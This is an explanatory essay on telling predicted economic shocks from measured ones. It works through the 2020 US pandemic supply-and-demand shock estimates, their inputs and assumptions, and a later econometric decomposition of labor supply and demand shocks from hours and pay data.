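# Predicting economic shocks from data collected before the crisis

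## What separates a predicted shock from a measured one

An economic shock is a sudden change in how much an economy can produce or how much people want to buy, caused by something outside normal business, such as an epidemic, an embargo or a new tariff. Economists can measure a shock by waiting for statistics on jobs, sales and output and inferring its size from them (an ex-post estimate). They can also predict its size without any data on the outcome (an ex-ante estimate), using older facts, such as which jobs need a worker on site and which industries buy from which, and an assumption about how the event will unfold. Later statistics can show the prediction to be wrong. Economists have made such predictions for the 2020 pandemic, for a halt to Russian gas deliveries to Germany in 2022, and for trade agreements such as NAFTA.

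On 16 April 2020, *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the immediate shocks threatened about 22% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) and 24% of jobs. The researchers stressed in their conclusion that these figures were "predictions, not measurements", though readers could easily have mistaken them for a report on current conditions because the country was in lockdown. The numbers for lost demand came from a 2006 study of an imaginary influenza pandemic by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The other two inputs were an index of how much work people can do from home and a list of non-essential industries. The researchers wrote that these two inputs "contain no pandemic-specific information" and could have come from any year.

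The list could not have existed in 2019, because it started from the Italian government's decree of 22 March 2020. The team then corrected it by hand with help from two colleagues who knew the situation in Italy. The estimate is still a prediction, because the decree showed which businesses the government had allowed to stay open, not how the closures affected output or employment. A prediction can use information collected during an event, as long as none of it is data on the outcome.

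### The parts of an estimate

A first-order shock is the immediate loss of labor supply or demand in one industry, such as the work waiters lose when a government closes restaurants. The restaurants then stop ordering from farms and laundries, and the waiters spend less in shops. The total impact is the loss of output after the shock has spread through suppliers, customers and incomes. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated only first-order shocks and expected the total impact to be substantially larger.

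Comparing a first-order prediction with a total outcome is an easy mistake. In a column on the economics site VoxEU, the same team noted that about 30 million Americans had by then lost their jobs, roughly 21% of workers, up from about 6 million when the team made its prediction of 24%. The two percentages are encouragingly close, but comparing them is a loose test of the prediction, because the count of lost jobs includes those lost to knock-on effects and leaves out people whom employers kept on the payroll with nothing to do.

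Every prediction also needs a scenario, an assumption about which industries close and for how long. The 22% is a rate of loss at one moment, so the loss would reach 22% of annual GDP only if the lockdown lasted a year. Six weeks at that rate would reduce a year's output by about 2.5%. Any loss is also relative to a baseline, the path the economy would have taken without the event, which nobody ever observes. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used the pre-pandemic level as their baseline.

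The rest is structural data, meaning slow-changing facts about an economy that forecasters assume still hold when the crisis comes. For the US estimate, these included employment by occupation and industry in May 2018. Another common kind is the input-output table, which lists how much each industry buys from every other industry. As *Epidemiological and economic impact of COVID-19 in the US* explains, an industry's output goes either to other industries as an intermediate input or to final buyers, and labor is counted among its costs, as part of "value added". If the steel industry makes $100 billion of steel a year and buys $30 billion of iron ore, it buys 30 cents of ore per dollar of steel. A forecaster can use that ratio to work out how far ore sales fall when steel orders do.

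To predict what happens to steel output when ore runs short, the forecaster needs both the table and a production function, a rule giving the output an industry can make from its labor and inputs. The strictest one in common use, the Leontief function, requires inputs in fixed proportions, so losing half of any input halves output. Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021) point out in *In and out of lockdown* that this rule produces an absurd result. Steel companies buy restaurant services, presumably for canteens and for entertaining clients, so a literal Leontief model predicts that steel output will collapse when restaurants close.

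Other production functions allow some replacement of one input by another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a firm can do this, as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs it uses when their relative price changes by 1%. The elasticity is zero for the Leontief function and one for the Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input's weight equals its share of costs. If ore makes up 30% of costs, losing half the ore and nothing else reduces steel output to 0.5 to the power 0.3, or about 81% of normal, under Cobb-Douglas. This unrealistically assumes that inputs such as electricity and canteen lunches can replace most of the missing ore. The Leontief function gives 50%. Both results use the same table and the same shortage, so the choice of production function can matter as much as the data.

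### Four dates to ask of any estimate

A reader can usually tell whether an estimate is a prediction or a measurement by checking when statisticians collected its data, when researchers chose the scenario and the model's parameters, when they published the estimate, and when statisticians measured the outcome.

A forecast is published before the outcome has been measured, and its authors present the number as what they expect to happen. On 21 May 2020, Pichler and colleagues released a forecast that UK GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019; the official estimate later put the fall at 22.1%. Their input-output table dated from 2014. More than half of the quarter had passed when they published, but nobody yet had a GDP figure for it.

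A conditional, or "what if", prediction is also made before the event, but the forecasters do not claim that the event will happen. In its severe scenario of 2006, the CBO assumed a flu that infected about 90 million Americans and killed more than 2 million. The textbook chapter OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* notes that a scenario-based forecast may have a low probability of occurring, whereas other judgmental forecasts aim at a likely outcome. The CBO was therefore not wrong just because no such flu arrived in 2007. Its numbers became testable when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues applied them to a real pandemic, though only roughly, because the virus was different.

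In a retrodiction, the analyst runs a model on pre-event data but chooses how to set it up after the event, when the outcome can be looked up. In February 2021 Pichler and colleagues published what they called a "post-mortem" of their own forecast, rerunning the model with other scenarios, production functions and parameters to see which versions came closest. The textbook chapter *Forecasting with regression* uses "ex post forecast" for a forecast in which the analyst fills in the actual later values of the explanatory variables but keeps the outcome out of the model. Despite the name, this is close to a retrodiction and is not a measurement.

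People disagree about how much less a good retrodiction is worth than a good forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. A practical argument for predictivism in economics is that economic models have many adjustable parts, so an analyst who already knows the outcome may, without any dishonesty, try twenty versions and publish the one that fits. The argument is weaker when the analyst had no room to adjust the model or reports all twenty versions.

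A nowcast is an estimate of the present or the very recent past from early data. Economists need nowcasts because many key statistics come out long after the period they describe and are then revised (Modugno, Reichlin and colleagues, 2012, *Nowcasting with Daily Data*). On 26 March 2020, for example, the French statistical office used survey data collected during the lockdown to estimate that the French economy was at around 65% of its normal level.

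A measured shock is based on data collected during or after the event. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* measures the pandemic's effect on Hungarian firms by the fall in each firm's number of employees in early 2020, using tax records covering about 160,000 firms. This still assumes that firms keep only the workers they need at their reduced level of production. That is reasonable for Hungary, which had no furlough schemes at the time. In a country where the state paid firms to keep idle staff, the same method would underestimate the shock.

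Papers can change after they first appear, so checking the publication date should include checking which version the figures come from. In April 2020, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that 22% of US GDP, 24% of jobs and 17% of wages were at risk. Their later journal version gives 20%, 23% and 16%. The differences are small, but anyone grading the prediction should use the first version or explain why they didn't.

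### Why a prediction and an outcome differ

Suppose a forecaster predicts a 15% fall in output and the statistics show 20%. The scenario may have been wrong because the government closed more industries than the forecaster assumed, or kept them closed for longer. The model or one of its inputs may also have been wrong, for example if the production function treats lunches as a substitute for iron ore. *Forecasting with regression* describes a way to separate these two kinds of error, in which the analyst runs the same model again with the actual course of the event in place of the assumed one. If the error disappears, the scenario was wrong, and if it remains, the problem is probably in the model or its inputs. This works only if the analyst changes nothing else. The analyst also needs a record of what actually happened, and it is easier to list which industries closed than to measure how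 much consumers feared infection.

A wrong baseline can also make a predicted shock differ from a measured one, and the error matters more when the shock is small. UK output fell 22.1% in the two quarters after the end of 2019. If it would otherwise have grown by 0.5%, the true loss was about 22.5%, a difference too small to change anyone's opinion of a forecast. But if a trade agreement raises output by 1% over ten years, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the assumed yearly growth rate adds up to about 1% over the same period, enough to hide the whole effect or double it.

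Lastly, the outcome data may be wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported an official US unemployment rate of 14.7% for April 2020. *Socio-Economic Impact of the Covid-19 Pandemic in the U.S* reproduces the agency's statement that the rate would have been almost five percentage points higher if the survey had counted as unemployed an unusually large group of workers recorded as employed but absent for "other reasons". The agency left the figure unchanged because its practice is to accept survey answers as recorded. A forecast of 19% would have been more than four points above the published rate but close to the corrected one.

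These errors can add up or cancel out. In an invented example, a forecaster expects a country's lockdown to cause a first-order shock of 16% of output. The forecaster's model assumes that each point of first-order shock reduces output by 1.25 points in total, so the forecast is a 20% fall. Output does fall by 20%, but the first-order shock was only 10%, because more people managed to work from home than the forecaster expected. Each point reduced output by two points because supply chains were fragile. A year later, the country has a milder lockdown, and everyone knows in advance that the first-order shock is 5%. The model forecasts a 6.25% fall, but output would fall by 10% if each point still reduced it by two.

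| | Forecaster's model | Actual economy |
|---|---|---|
| First lockdown, first-order shock | 16% | 10% |
| Total loss per point of first-order shock | 1.25 | 2 |
| First lockdown, total impact | 20% | 20% |
| Second lockdown, first-order shock | 5% | 5% |
| Second lockdown, total impact | 6.25% | 10% |

The model that looked perfect now misses more than a third of the loss. It would have been a poor guide to policy the first time too. In the model, only 4 of the 20 points came from knock-on effects, when 10 really came from losses spreading through supply chains, so a government that believed it would have worked almost entirely on getting people back to their workplaces. The headline figure could not have revealed this error. A survey of how many people were working in the first weeks would have revealed it, and an industry-by-industry comparison might have.

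Models of this type can match the recorded fall by luck. Pichler and colleagues found that severe shocks combined with a Leontief production function produce an almost complete collapse of the economy, that small shocks combined with a very flexible production function produce too mild a recession, and that various combinations in between come close to the recorded fall. They asked how far their own forecast had succeeded by "getting things right vs. just getting lucky".

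### Why predict at all

Measurements are usually better than predictions, but they arrive after decisions have to be made. Britain began to lift its lockdown in May 2020, before official GDP figures for April to June could exist. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues released their industry-by-industry shocks for the United States before they had a model of the total impact, so that governments and other researchers could use the numbers in their own models while support for workers and firms was still under discussion.

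Some of the questions governments ask can't be answered by waiting for measurements. In May 2020, the first version of the paper by Pichler and colleagues weighed the economic gains from reopening particular industries against the additional infections. A government can carry out only one reopening plan at a time, so statistics would never show what the rejected plans would have done.

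## Building a shock estimate from pre-crisis data: the United States in 2020

In April 2020, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated how much of each US industry's work would stop if the authorities closed non-essential workplaces, and how much of its sales it would lose as customers tried to avoid infection. They took the larger of the two losses in each industry and added these up across the economy. A reader with the published tables can redo most of this on a calculator, so it is fairly easy to see which assumptions the answer depends on.

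### Work that people can do at home

The first calculation starts from O*NET, a database of standardized job descriptions that the US Department of Labor sponsors. O*NET breaks each occupation down into work activities, such as repairing machines or preparing reports. The team used a version with 332 kinds of activity, and four of the researchers judged whether a person could do each one at home. The calculation then classifies each activity as either possible at home or not. An occupation's Remote Labor Index is the share of its activities that are possible at home, so an occupation with four such activities out of ten has an index of 40%.

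Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues left out ten occupations with fewer than five listed activities, among them athletes, models and meat packers, presumably because a single rating would affect their index too much. In a data release of 8 April 2020, they enlarged the sample from 660 occupations to 740. Those 740 cover 136.8 million workers, or 95% of the employees in the official figures for May 2018, which exclude about 16 million self-employed people.

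The team calculated each industry's index by averaging the indexes of its occupations, weighted by how many people the industry employs in each. Suppose an industry employs 70 machine operators with an index of 10% and 30 accountants with an index of 80%. The industry's index is 0.7 × 10% plus 0.3 × 80%, or 31%. In the real data, banks and insurers scored a little over 70% and restaurants 36%. For the economy as a whole, the team concluded that 56% of workers could not do their jobs remotely.

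The figure for restaurants looks odd, since a restaurant where nobody may cook or serve does not keep 36% of its output. It follows from two assumptions the team stated openly, that every activity counts equally and that when some activities stop, the others stay as productive as before. A cook can plan menus and order ingredients from home, so the index includes those activities in the restaurant's remaining output even when its kitchen is closed.

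The same assumptions probably explain two index scores that the researchers flagged as wrong, 70% for real estate agents and 63% for retail salespersons. Much of the work in these jobs is talking, negotiating and keeping records, which people can do at home. Showing the house or standing in the shop counts as just one more activity, although a sale often depends on it. The researchers described such cases as exceptions and expected a more detailed list of activities to fix them.

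Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, economists at the University of Chicago, built the best-known rival index that spring. They also used O*NET, but they looked for conditions that rule out working from home. According to a table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, an occupation fails their test if it scores 4 or more for any one of handling and moving objects, operating vehicles, or repairing mechanical equipment, or if it scores 4.5 or more for working outdoors exposed to the weather. An occupation in which seven out of ten activities are possible at home therefore counts as 70% on the Remote Labor Index but may count as zero on Dingel and Neiman's index.

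Under the yes-or-no test, people can do 37% of US jobs entirely at home, while the Remote Labor Index implies that 44% of work can be done remotely. The first figure is lower, as expected, because the test gives no credit for part of a job. A fraction suits occupations in which only some tasks can be done at home, such as a manager who visits a site twice a week. The yes-or-no test is better for jobs with one indispensable physical task. It also requires judgment in choosing the conditions. The bureau's table shows both the original test and a second version that drops the condition on exposure to disease, adds conditions on working in open vehicles and in high places, and lowers the cutoff for bad weather to 4.

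The Remote Labor Index has no separate test for face-to-face contact with customers. In Dingel and Neiman's index, an occupation also fails if working directly with the public is very important to it. *Business disruptions from social distancing* (Koren and Pető, 2020) also uses O*NET data, with separate indicators for communication with co-workers and with customers. A measure of customer contact would have prevented the retail error, because shop assistants deal with customers in person. Nestoriak and Oh (2025) of the Bureau of Labor Statistics used a language model to sort task descriptions from one of the bureau's surveys into O*NET's activities, then looked at which tasks go with telework. Their approach replaces researchers' opinions with evidence about what people do, but it needs data on telework, which the pandemic changed greatly.

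### Industries that stay open

Working from home matters only for people whose workplace has closed. Nurses can do little of their work at home, but hospitals stay open. The team therefore needed a list of industries that a government would keep running. In April 2020 the US government had not produced a definitive list, but Italy had, and the Italian list included industry codes that made it possible to match it to American statistics.

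Italy used the European industry classification, NACE, while US employment data use the North American one, NAICS. The European Commission publishes a conversion table for the broader codes, but the most detailed NACE codes differ from country to country, so the researchers matched those to NAICS by hand. The first result classed sightseeing tours as essential, because transport was essential, and funeral services as non-essential. The researchers then reviewed the list and moved grocery stores, pharmacies and similar shops, gas stations and funeral services to the essential side. They moved sightseeing, software publishing, film, sound recording and some amusements to the non-essential side, and added all of government as essential.

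After this, 612 of the 1,057 most detailed US industries counted as essential. Employment figures by occupation exist only for broader groups, so the researchers gave each group an essential score, the share of its detailed industries that counted as essential. A group with four detailed industries, three of them essential, scores 75%. The score doesn't account for how many people work in each detailed industry, so the researchers had to assume that workers were spread evenly across the detailed industries in a group.

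That assumption can cause large errors. In the preprint's table, food and beverage stores have an essential score of only 43%, even though grocery stores, which employ most of the industry's workers, had just been added to the essential list. The likely cause is that small specialist shops have several codes of their own and count as heavily as supermarkets. Truck transportation has a score of zero, while rail, air and pipeline transport all score 100%. Trucks kept delivering food in Italy, so the zero is probably a conversion error.

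About 64% of US workers were in essential industries. Pichler and colleagues later reused the Remote Labor Index and the essential scores in their model of the United Kingdom.

### From two scores to a supply shock

Work stops only if it is both non-essential and impossible to do at home. The team turned this into a formula for each industry:

supply shock = −(1 − essential score) × (1 − Remote Labor Index)

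Hotels and other accommodation have an essential score of 50% and a Remote Labor Index of 33%. Half of the work is non-essential, and two-thirds of that half can't be done from home, so the supply shock is −0.5 × 0.67, or about −34%. An industry with an essential score of 100% has no supply shock, whatever its Remote Labor Index.

Multiplying the two shares assumes that they are independent, meaning that essential work in an industry is as suited to home working as the rest. For an invented industry in which half the work is essential and half can be done at home, the formula gives a loss of 25%. But if the essential half consists of warehouse workers and the other half of office staff who can work at home, everyone keeps working and the loss is zero. If the office staff are the essential half instead, all the warehouse workers stop and the loss is 50%.

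To support the independence assumption, the researchers reported a correlation of just 0.03 between the two scores across industries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula requires the two kinds of work to be unrelated within each industry. The correlation shows only that industries with high essential scores do not tend to have high or low home-working scores, and it could be zero even if every industry resembled the warehouse example. Across occupations the correlation was 0.30, and the researchers warned that their results for occupations were more sensitive to the assumption.

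The estimate of lost GDP also assumes that a given percentage fall in an industry's labor reduces its value added by the same percentage. Value added is what an industry produces minus what it buys from other industries, and the total across all industries is GDP. The assumption is reasonable for hairdressing but fails for real estate. Real estate was not on the Italian list and its Remote Labor Index is 47%, so its supply shock is −53%. Yet much of its output is rent, which tenants owe even when agents cannot show apartments.

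Real estate is large enough for this to affect the national figure. Its output was about $1.8 trillion in 2018, more than construction's. Even if only half of that was value added, a 53% loss would be more than two percentage points of GDP, out of a total predicted loss of 22%.

The retail misratings also affect the predicted job losses. General merchandise stores, which include department stores and supercenters, have an essential score of zero and an index of 51%, so the predicted loss is 49% of their 3.2 million jobs, or about 1.6 million. If only a quarter of the work could be done at home, the predicted loss would be 2.4 million. But many of these stores sell groceries and stayed open, so their essential score was also too low. That error raises the predicted loss, while the overstated index lowers it.

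### Customers who stay away

The team used the Congressional Budget Office's *A Potential Influenza Pandemic* (2005, revised July 2006) to estimate lost demand. Officials were worried about bird flu at the time, and the CBO wanted to estimate roughly how a pandemic would affect the economy. It found no estimates of the short-run economic effects of the three flu pandemics of the 20th century, so it relied loosely on Hong Kong's experience with SARS, a respiratory disease that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2003 and killed nearly 800.

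Hong Kong's people had reacted strongly to a fairly small number of SARS cases. In April 2003, retail sales were 15% lower than a year earlier and visitor arrivals were 63% lower. Even after the outcome data were available, economists disagreed about the total damage. One model estimated that Hong Kong's output for 2003 was 2.6% below what it would otherwise have been, while another study found only a mild effect and described forecasts of a 1.2-point loss of growth as too pessimistic.

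The CBO used this evidence, and its judgment of how much face-to-face contact each industry needs, to estimate how demand would change in each industry. In the severe scenario, demand falls by 80% for restaurants, hotels, arts and recreation, by 67% in transport, and by 10% in manufacturing, construction and retail. It does not change in finance, education and government, and it rises by 15% in health care. The agency called these figures "extremely rough". In its mild scenario, each change is about a quarter as large.

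The 67% figure is probably based partly on air travel, since airline arrivals in Hong Kong fell by nearly two-thirds between March and April 2003. The CBO's table applies it to air travel, rail and transit, but Del Rio-Chanona's team applied it to all of transport and warehousing, including trucks, couriers and the postal service. Only about 1.2 million of the sector's 6 million employees worked in the three industries the CBO had listed. The wider use is also hard to reconcile with the CBO's reasoning, because the agency expected online purchases, which have to be delivered, to make up for some of the lost sales in shops.

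The CBO assumed that restaurants and theaters would lose business because customers were afraid or because the authorities closed them. The 2020 team used the same figures for a demand shock alone and counted closures separately, as a supply shock. Adding the two shocks would have counted some closures twice, but the team did not add them.

The researchers also said they could not tell whether the CBO's figures referred to spending by final customers or to each industry's total sales. If they referred to total sales, the 10% for manufacturing might already include canceled orders from other businesses. It would then not be a pure first-order shock, and a model that added knock-on effects would count some of them twice.

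### Taking the worse of the two

When an industry loses both staff and customers, its output falls by the larger of the two losses, not by their sum. In their VoxEU column, the researchers give the example of an industry that can still produce 70% of its normal output. If customers want 90% less than usual, it sells 10% of normal, because nobody buys the rest. If they want only 20% less, it sells 70%, because it can't make any more.

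For hotels, the supply shock is 34% and the demand shock is 80%, so the total shock is the larger of the two, 80%. The industry employed about 2.1 million people, and a proportional cut would put about 1.7 million jobs at risk. Its yearly output was $282 billion, so if the shock lasted three months, as the CBO had assumed, the lost output would be about $56 billion.

The table below applies the rule to other industries, using the scores in the preprint.

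| Industry | Essential score | Remote Labor Index | Supply shock | Demand shock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and bars | 0% | 36% | −64% | −80% | −80% |
| Hotels and other accommodation | 50% | 33% | −34% | −80% | −80% |
| Air transport | 100% | 29% | 0% | −67% | −67% |
| Trucking | 0% | 32% | −68% | −67% | −68% |
| Vehicle and aircraft manufacturing | 9% | 37% | −58% | −10% | −58% |
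| Real estate | 0% | 47% | −53% | 0% | −53% |
| Insurance | 100% | 71% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hospitals | 100% | 36% | 0% | +15% | 0% |

The estimated shock to hospitals is zero because the team assumed that the number of people able to work there would not immediately increase, so hospitals could not provide more care for extra patients until they hired more staff.

Because the rule takes the larger of the supply and demand shocks, it can hide mistakes. The Remote Labor Index for restaurants is too high, but this matters little because the loss of customers is larger than the supply shock. In trucking, the 68% supply shock comes from an essential score that is probably wrong, and the 67% demand shock comes from a figure that the CBO meant for passengers and railroads. Correcting either number alone would barely change the total, so someone checking the inputs one at a time would conclude that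 neither mattered.

Taking the larger of the two losses also assumes that they fall on the same output. That holds when every firm in an industry is alike. But if the government closes half the shops in a town and fear drives customers away from the rest, the two losses must be added together, and taking only the larger would understate the total.

The estimate for jobs has a similar problem. According to the preprint's appendix, the team averaged the supply shocks and the demand shocks separately across all the industries that employ an occupation, then took the worse average. Suppose half of all bookkeepers work in an industry where closures stop 60% of the work, and half in an industry that loses 60% of its customers. Both averages are 30%, so the estimated loss is 30%. Taking the worse shock in each industry before averaging would give 60%. The published figure for jobs is therefore probably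 lower than the team's own inputs imply.

### The predicted losses

These are the economy-wide results, with the journal version's totals in the last row:

| | Jobs | Wages | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply shock alone | −21% | −15% | −18% |
| Demand shock alone | −13% | −8% | −8% |
| Combined, April 2020 preprint | −24% | −17% | −22% |
| Combined, journal version | −23% | −16% | −20% |

In each column, the combined loss is larger than either shock alone but smaller than their sum, because many industries face both shocks. The supply shock is always the larger of the two, partly because the estimates include only first-order shocks. The team expected demand to matter much more once laid-off workers cut their spending.

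Wages fall by less than jobs because the occupations at risk are mostly badly paid. The preprint predicted that the lowest-paid quarter of workers would lose 42% of their jobs and the best-paid quarter 7%. Cooks, waiters and dishwashers face both shocks, while managers and software developers mostly face neither. Despite their low pay, the bottom quarter would account for 30% of all lost wages. Predictions for separate wage groups are harder to get right by accident than a single national figure, and researchers can check them against later surveys in more detail.

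GDP falls by 22% and wages by 17%, a gap the researchers attributed to heavy losses in industries that use a lot of capital. Real estate is the extreme case, with $1.8 trillion of output and only 1.6 million employees. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from treating rent as if it depended on estate agents' working hours.

All three totals were one or two points smaller in the journal version, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues published on 29 August 2020. The team gave no reason for the change in the journal abstract or in the notes to a later data release, which added code to reproduce the study from scratch. Corrections to individual scores seem the likeliest reason, because the preprint was rushed and contains some inconsistencies. For instance, its text puts 64% of workers in essential industries, while one of its tables has 68%. A different treatment of health care seems less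 likely, because the team had already tried letting that sector grow in the preprint and got 22%, 15% and 21%, which do not match the journal totals. The team had also planned to use a finer list of activities, but the later data release still contains ratings for the broader ones.

### How much of 2020 was in the inputs

The researchers' claim to have used no pandemic-specific information holds for some of the inputs but not for others.

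| Input | When it was made | Information from the pandemic? |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET's descriptions of work activities | Before the pandemic | No |
| Employment and output by industry | 2018 | No |
| The CBO's falls in demand | 2005–2006 | No |
| Ratings of what people can do at home | By early April 2020 | None directly |
| List of essential industries | 22 March 2020, then corrected by hand | Yes |
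| Choice of the severe flu scenario | Spring 2020 | Yes |
| Decision to leave out illness | Spring 2020 | Yes |

The ratings are a borderline case of pre-crisis data. Anyone could have made them in 2015, since they require only the list of activities and an opinion, but the raters made them just after offices and schools around the world had moved online. Education is among the highest-scoring occupational groups, and a rater in 2015 might have hesitated to say that teachers could do most of their work from home.

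Choosing the severe scenario over the mild one required knowing that the new disease was serious, but the choice had a limited effect on the prediction. Supply shocks alone account for a 21% loss of jobs, and because the estimate always uses the larger of the supply and demand shocks, weaker demand shocks could not have brought the total below that. With the CBO's mild figures, the predicted loss would have been between 21% and 24% for jobs and between 18% and 22% for GDP.

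The decision to leave out illness is easier to miss. In the CBO's severe scenario, 30% of workers in most industries fall ill, the survivors miss three weeks of work, and 2.5% of the sick die. Illness accounts for a loss of about 2.25% of a year's GDP, more than half of the 4.25% total. Del Rio-Chanona's team kept the CBO's demand figures but dropped this part. To justify this, they took Italy's count of 132,547 confirmed cases, doubled it on the assumption that the epidemic there was at its peak, and multiplied by four to allow for undetected cases. The result was under 2% of the population, far fewer people than the lockdown was keeping from work. The decision was sensible, but it required data from the pandemic.

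The old CBO study would also have been a poor guide to 2020 by itself. Its demand figures fit the new estimate quite well, since an 8% loss of GDP lasting three months is 2% of a year's output, about the same as the CBO's figure. But the CBO didn't model a lockdown that closed much of the economy. It mentioned quarantine and travel restrictions as possible responses and thought they would have little effect on overall deaths. It modeled lost labor as a result of sickness, fear and caring for relatives.

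The estimate therefore depended most on the Italian list. An analyst in 2019 could have had the same Remote Labor Index and CBO study, but would have had to guess which industries a government would close. If none closed, the supply shock would be zero, and the demand shock alone would eliminate about 13% of jobs. If all work that people could not do at home had to stop, the job loss would be at least 56%.

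## Measuring the same shocks afterwards

Official statistics for April 2020 came out on 8 May, three weeks after del Rio-Chanona and colleagues published their prediction for the United States. Hours on private payrolls had fallen by 15% in a month. That figure doesn't show whether people had stopped coming to work or employers had run out of work for them. Four days later, Brinca, Duarte and Faria-e-Castro released the first version of a paper that tries to separate the two causes. The final working version, *Measuring Labor Supply and Demand Shocks during COVID-19* (2021), infers them from monthly data on hours and real (inflation-adjusted) hourly pay.

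### Reading shocks from hours and pay

If workers withdraw from the labor market, employers compete for those who remain, so hours fall and pay rises. If employers cut back, workers compete for the remaining jobs, so hours and pay both fall.

| Hours | Pay | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Rises | Labor supply fell |
| Fall | Falls | Labor demand fell |
| Rise | Falls | Labor supply rose |
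| Rise | Rises | Labor demand rose |

The last column says "more likely" because supply and demand can both move in the same month, as Brinca, Duarte and Faria-e-Castro (2020), in *Is the COVID-19 Pandemic a Supply or a Demand Shock?*, allow for in their summary for general readers. To divide a fall in hours between the two, an economist also needs to know how strongly workers and employers respond to pay. Without the terms for earlier months, the model is two equations:

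change in hours = a × change in pay + supply shock

change in hours = b × change in pay + demand shock

Here a is the elasticity of labor supply, the percentage by which workers increase their hours when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of labor demand, b, is negative because employers want fewer hours when pay is higher. Anyone who knows both elasticities and observes hours and pay can solve for the two shocks.

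Average hourly pay rose from $28.67 in March to $30.01 in April, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2020). In the logarithmic units economists use for such models, pay rose 4.6 points, and the 15% fall in hours is 16.2 points. If the supply elasticity a is 0.6, the demand elasticity b is −0.6, and we ignore inflation, the supply shock is −16.2 − 0.6 × 4.6, or −19.0, and the demand shock is −16.2 + 0.6 × 4.6, or −13.4. Because the elasticities are the same size, each shock reduces hours by half its own size, so supply accounts for 9.5 of the 16.2 points, a little under 60%.

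Supply's share of the fall depends heavily on the elasticities. If b is −2 instead, supply accounts for about 90% of the fall. If a is 2 and b is −0.6, it accounts for about 36%. All these elasticities are within the ranges that Brinca and colleagues considered plausible from earlier research. They gave a 90% probability to a supply elasticity between 0.1 and 2.2, and the same probability to a demand elasticity between −2.2 and −0.1.

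They then narrowed the range with a Bayesian structural vector autoregression, estimated on data from March 2006 to February 2020. This model predicts each month's growth in hours and pay from their growth in the previous four months. The surprise is the difference between actual and predicted growth. The structural part of the model divides the surprise into supply and demand with equations like the two above, and the Bayesian part uses the data to revise the initial beliefs about the elasticities. The economists left March to May 2020 out of the estimation because such extreme months could distort it, then applied the estimated model to those months. Their measurement of the pandemic therefore depends on relationships estimated before it, as a prediction does.

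### Two-thirds supply

Brinca and colleagues found that growth in private-sector hours in April was 16.24 points below its historical average, and attributed 68.8% of the shortfall to labor supply. In March the shortfall was much smaller, and supply's share was 71.5%. Leisure and hospitality had the largest loss in April, at 63 points (about 47% in ordinary percentages), with 63% of it due to supply. Financial activities lost only 3 points, and utilities hardly changed. Demand explained an above-average share of the loss in manufacturing and information (40% in both) and in education and health services (45%). When states began to reopen in May, leisure and hospitality regained 19 points, mostly through supply, as expected if closures had caused much of the loss.

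A labor supply shock in this model is anything that reduces the hours people work at a given wage, including fear of infection, more generous unemployment benefits and closure orders. Closure orders are an awkward case because a waiter whose restaurant has to close is no less willing to work. Brinca and colleagues treat an order as a cap on hours, which should raise pay and so be measured as a supply shock. But if the restaurant lays everyone off and pay does not change, the simple equations split the loss between supply and demand according to the elasticities alone, with half attributed to each if the elasticities are equal.

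The rise in average pay is therefore important to the result, but much of it did not come from workers getting raises. If a restaurant pays a chef $25 an hour and two dishwashers $12 each, its average wage is $16.33. If it lays off the dishwashers, the average rises to $25. The Bureau of Labor Statistics said that the increase in April largely reflected job losses among lower-paid workers. *The short-term economic consequences of COVID-19*, which uses household survey data up to June 2020 and adjusts for workers' individual characteristics, finds a rise in hourly wages too small to distinguish from zero. It also adjusts for the local course of the epidemic, and that adjustment may have removed part of any real rise.

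Brinca and colleagues tested for this problem in several ways. When they used only production and non-supervisory workers, a more uniform group, supply's share in April was still 68%. They also calculated what would have happened to average pay if employers had laid off the worst-paid occupations first and nothing else had changed. Average pay in clothing stores would have tripled in April, but it rose by 11%. This rules out only the most extreme version of the objection, because much less selective layoffs could still have produced the whole 11% rise.

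In another test, they assumed that hourly pay had not risen. Supply's share fell from 74% to 63% in clothing stores and from 52% to 49% in hotels, and rose from 51% to 52% in restaurants. With flat pay, though, the split comes mainly from the elasticities, so shares of around half are not strong evidence about the pandemic. The evidence for a large role for supply is stronger than the evidence for the figure of two-thirds.

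Brinca and colleagues also warn that changes in the model's parameters can look like shocks. Fear of infection might reduce the hours people offer at the usual wage, which is a supply shock, but it might also change how much more they would work for a higher wage, which is a change in the elasticity. The model assumes that the elasticities and the effects of earlier months stayed the same, so either change would appear as a shock in its estimates. They say they cannot separate the two with only a few months of data.

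### Using telework to check the measurement

To check their results, Brinca and colleagues compared the supply shocks in 13 sectors with Dingel and Neiman's estimates of how many jobs people can do at home. Sectors with more such jobs had smaller supply shocks in April. The correlation was 0.58, so the share of these jobs explained about a third of the variation, and a relationship this strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The correlation was just as strong without leisure and hospitality, the clear outlier. In May the pattern reversed as sectors reopened, and in April 2019 there was no significant relationship.

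This agreement is informative because the telework index was based on job descriptions, while the shocks were measured from hours and pay. But it counts only once, so if economists use the index to support their measured shocks, a forecaster can't then cite those shocks as fresh evidence that the index works.

It is also weaker evidence about supply than about which sectors suffered. The same telework figures correlated at 0.50 with the demand shocks, not much below the 0.58 for supply. This is unsurprising, because jobs that people can't do at home often involve serving customers in person, and those customers stayed away. Without leisure and hospitality, the correlation with demand fell to 0.38, which gives some support to the supply interpretation, but 12 sectors are too few to settle the question.

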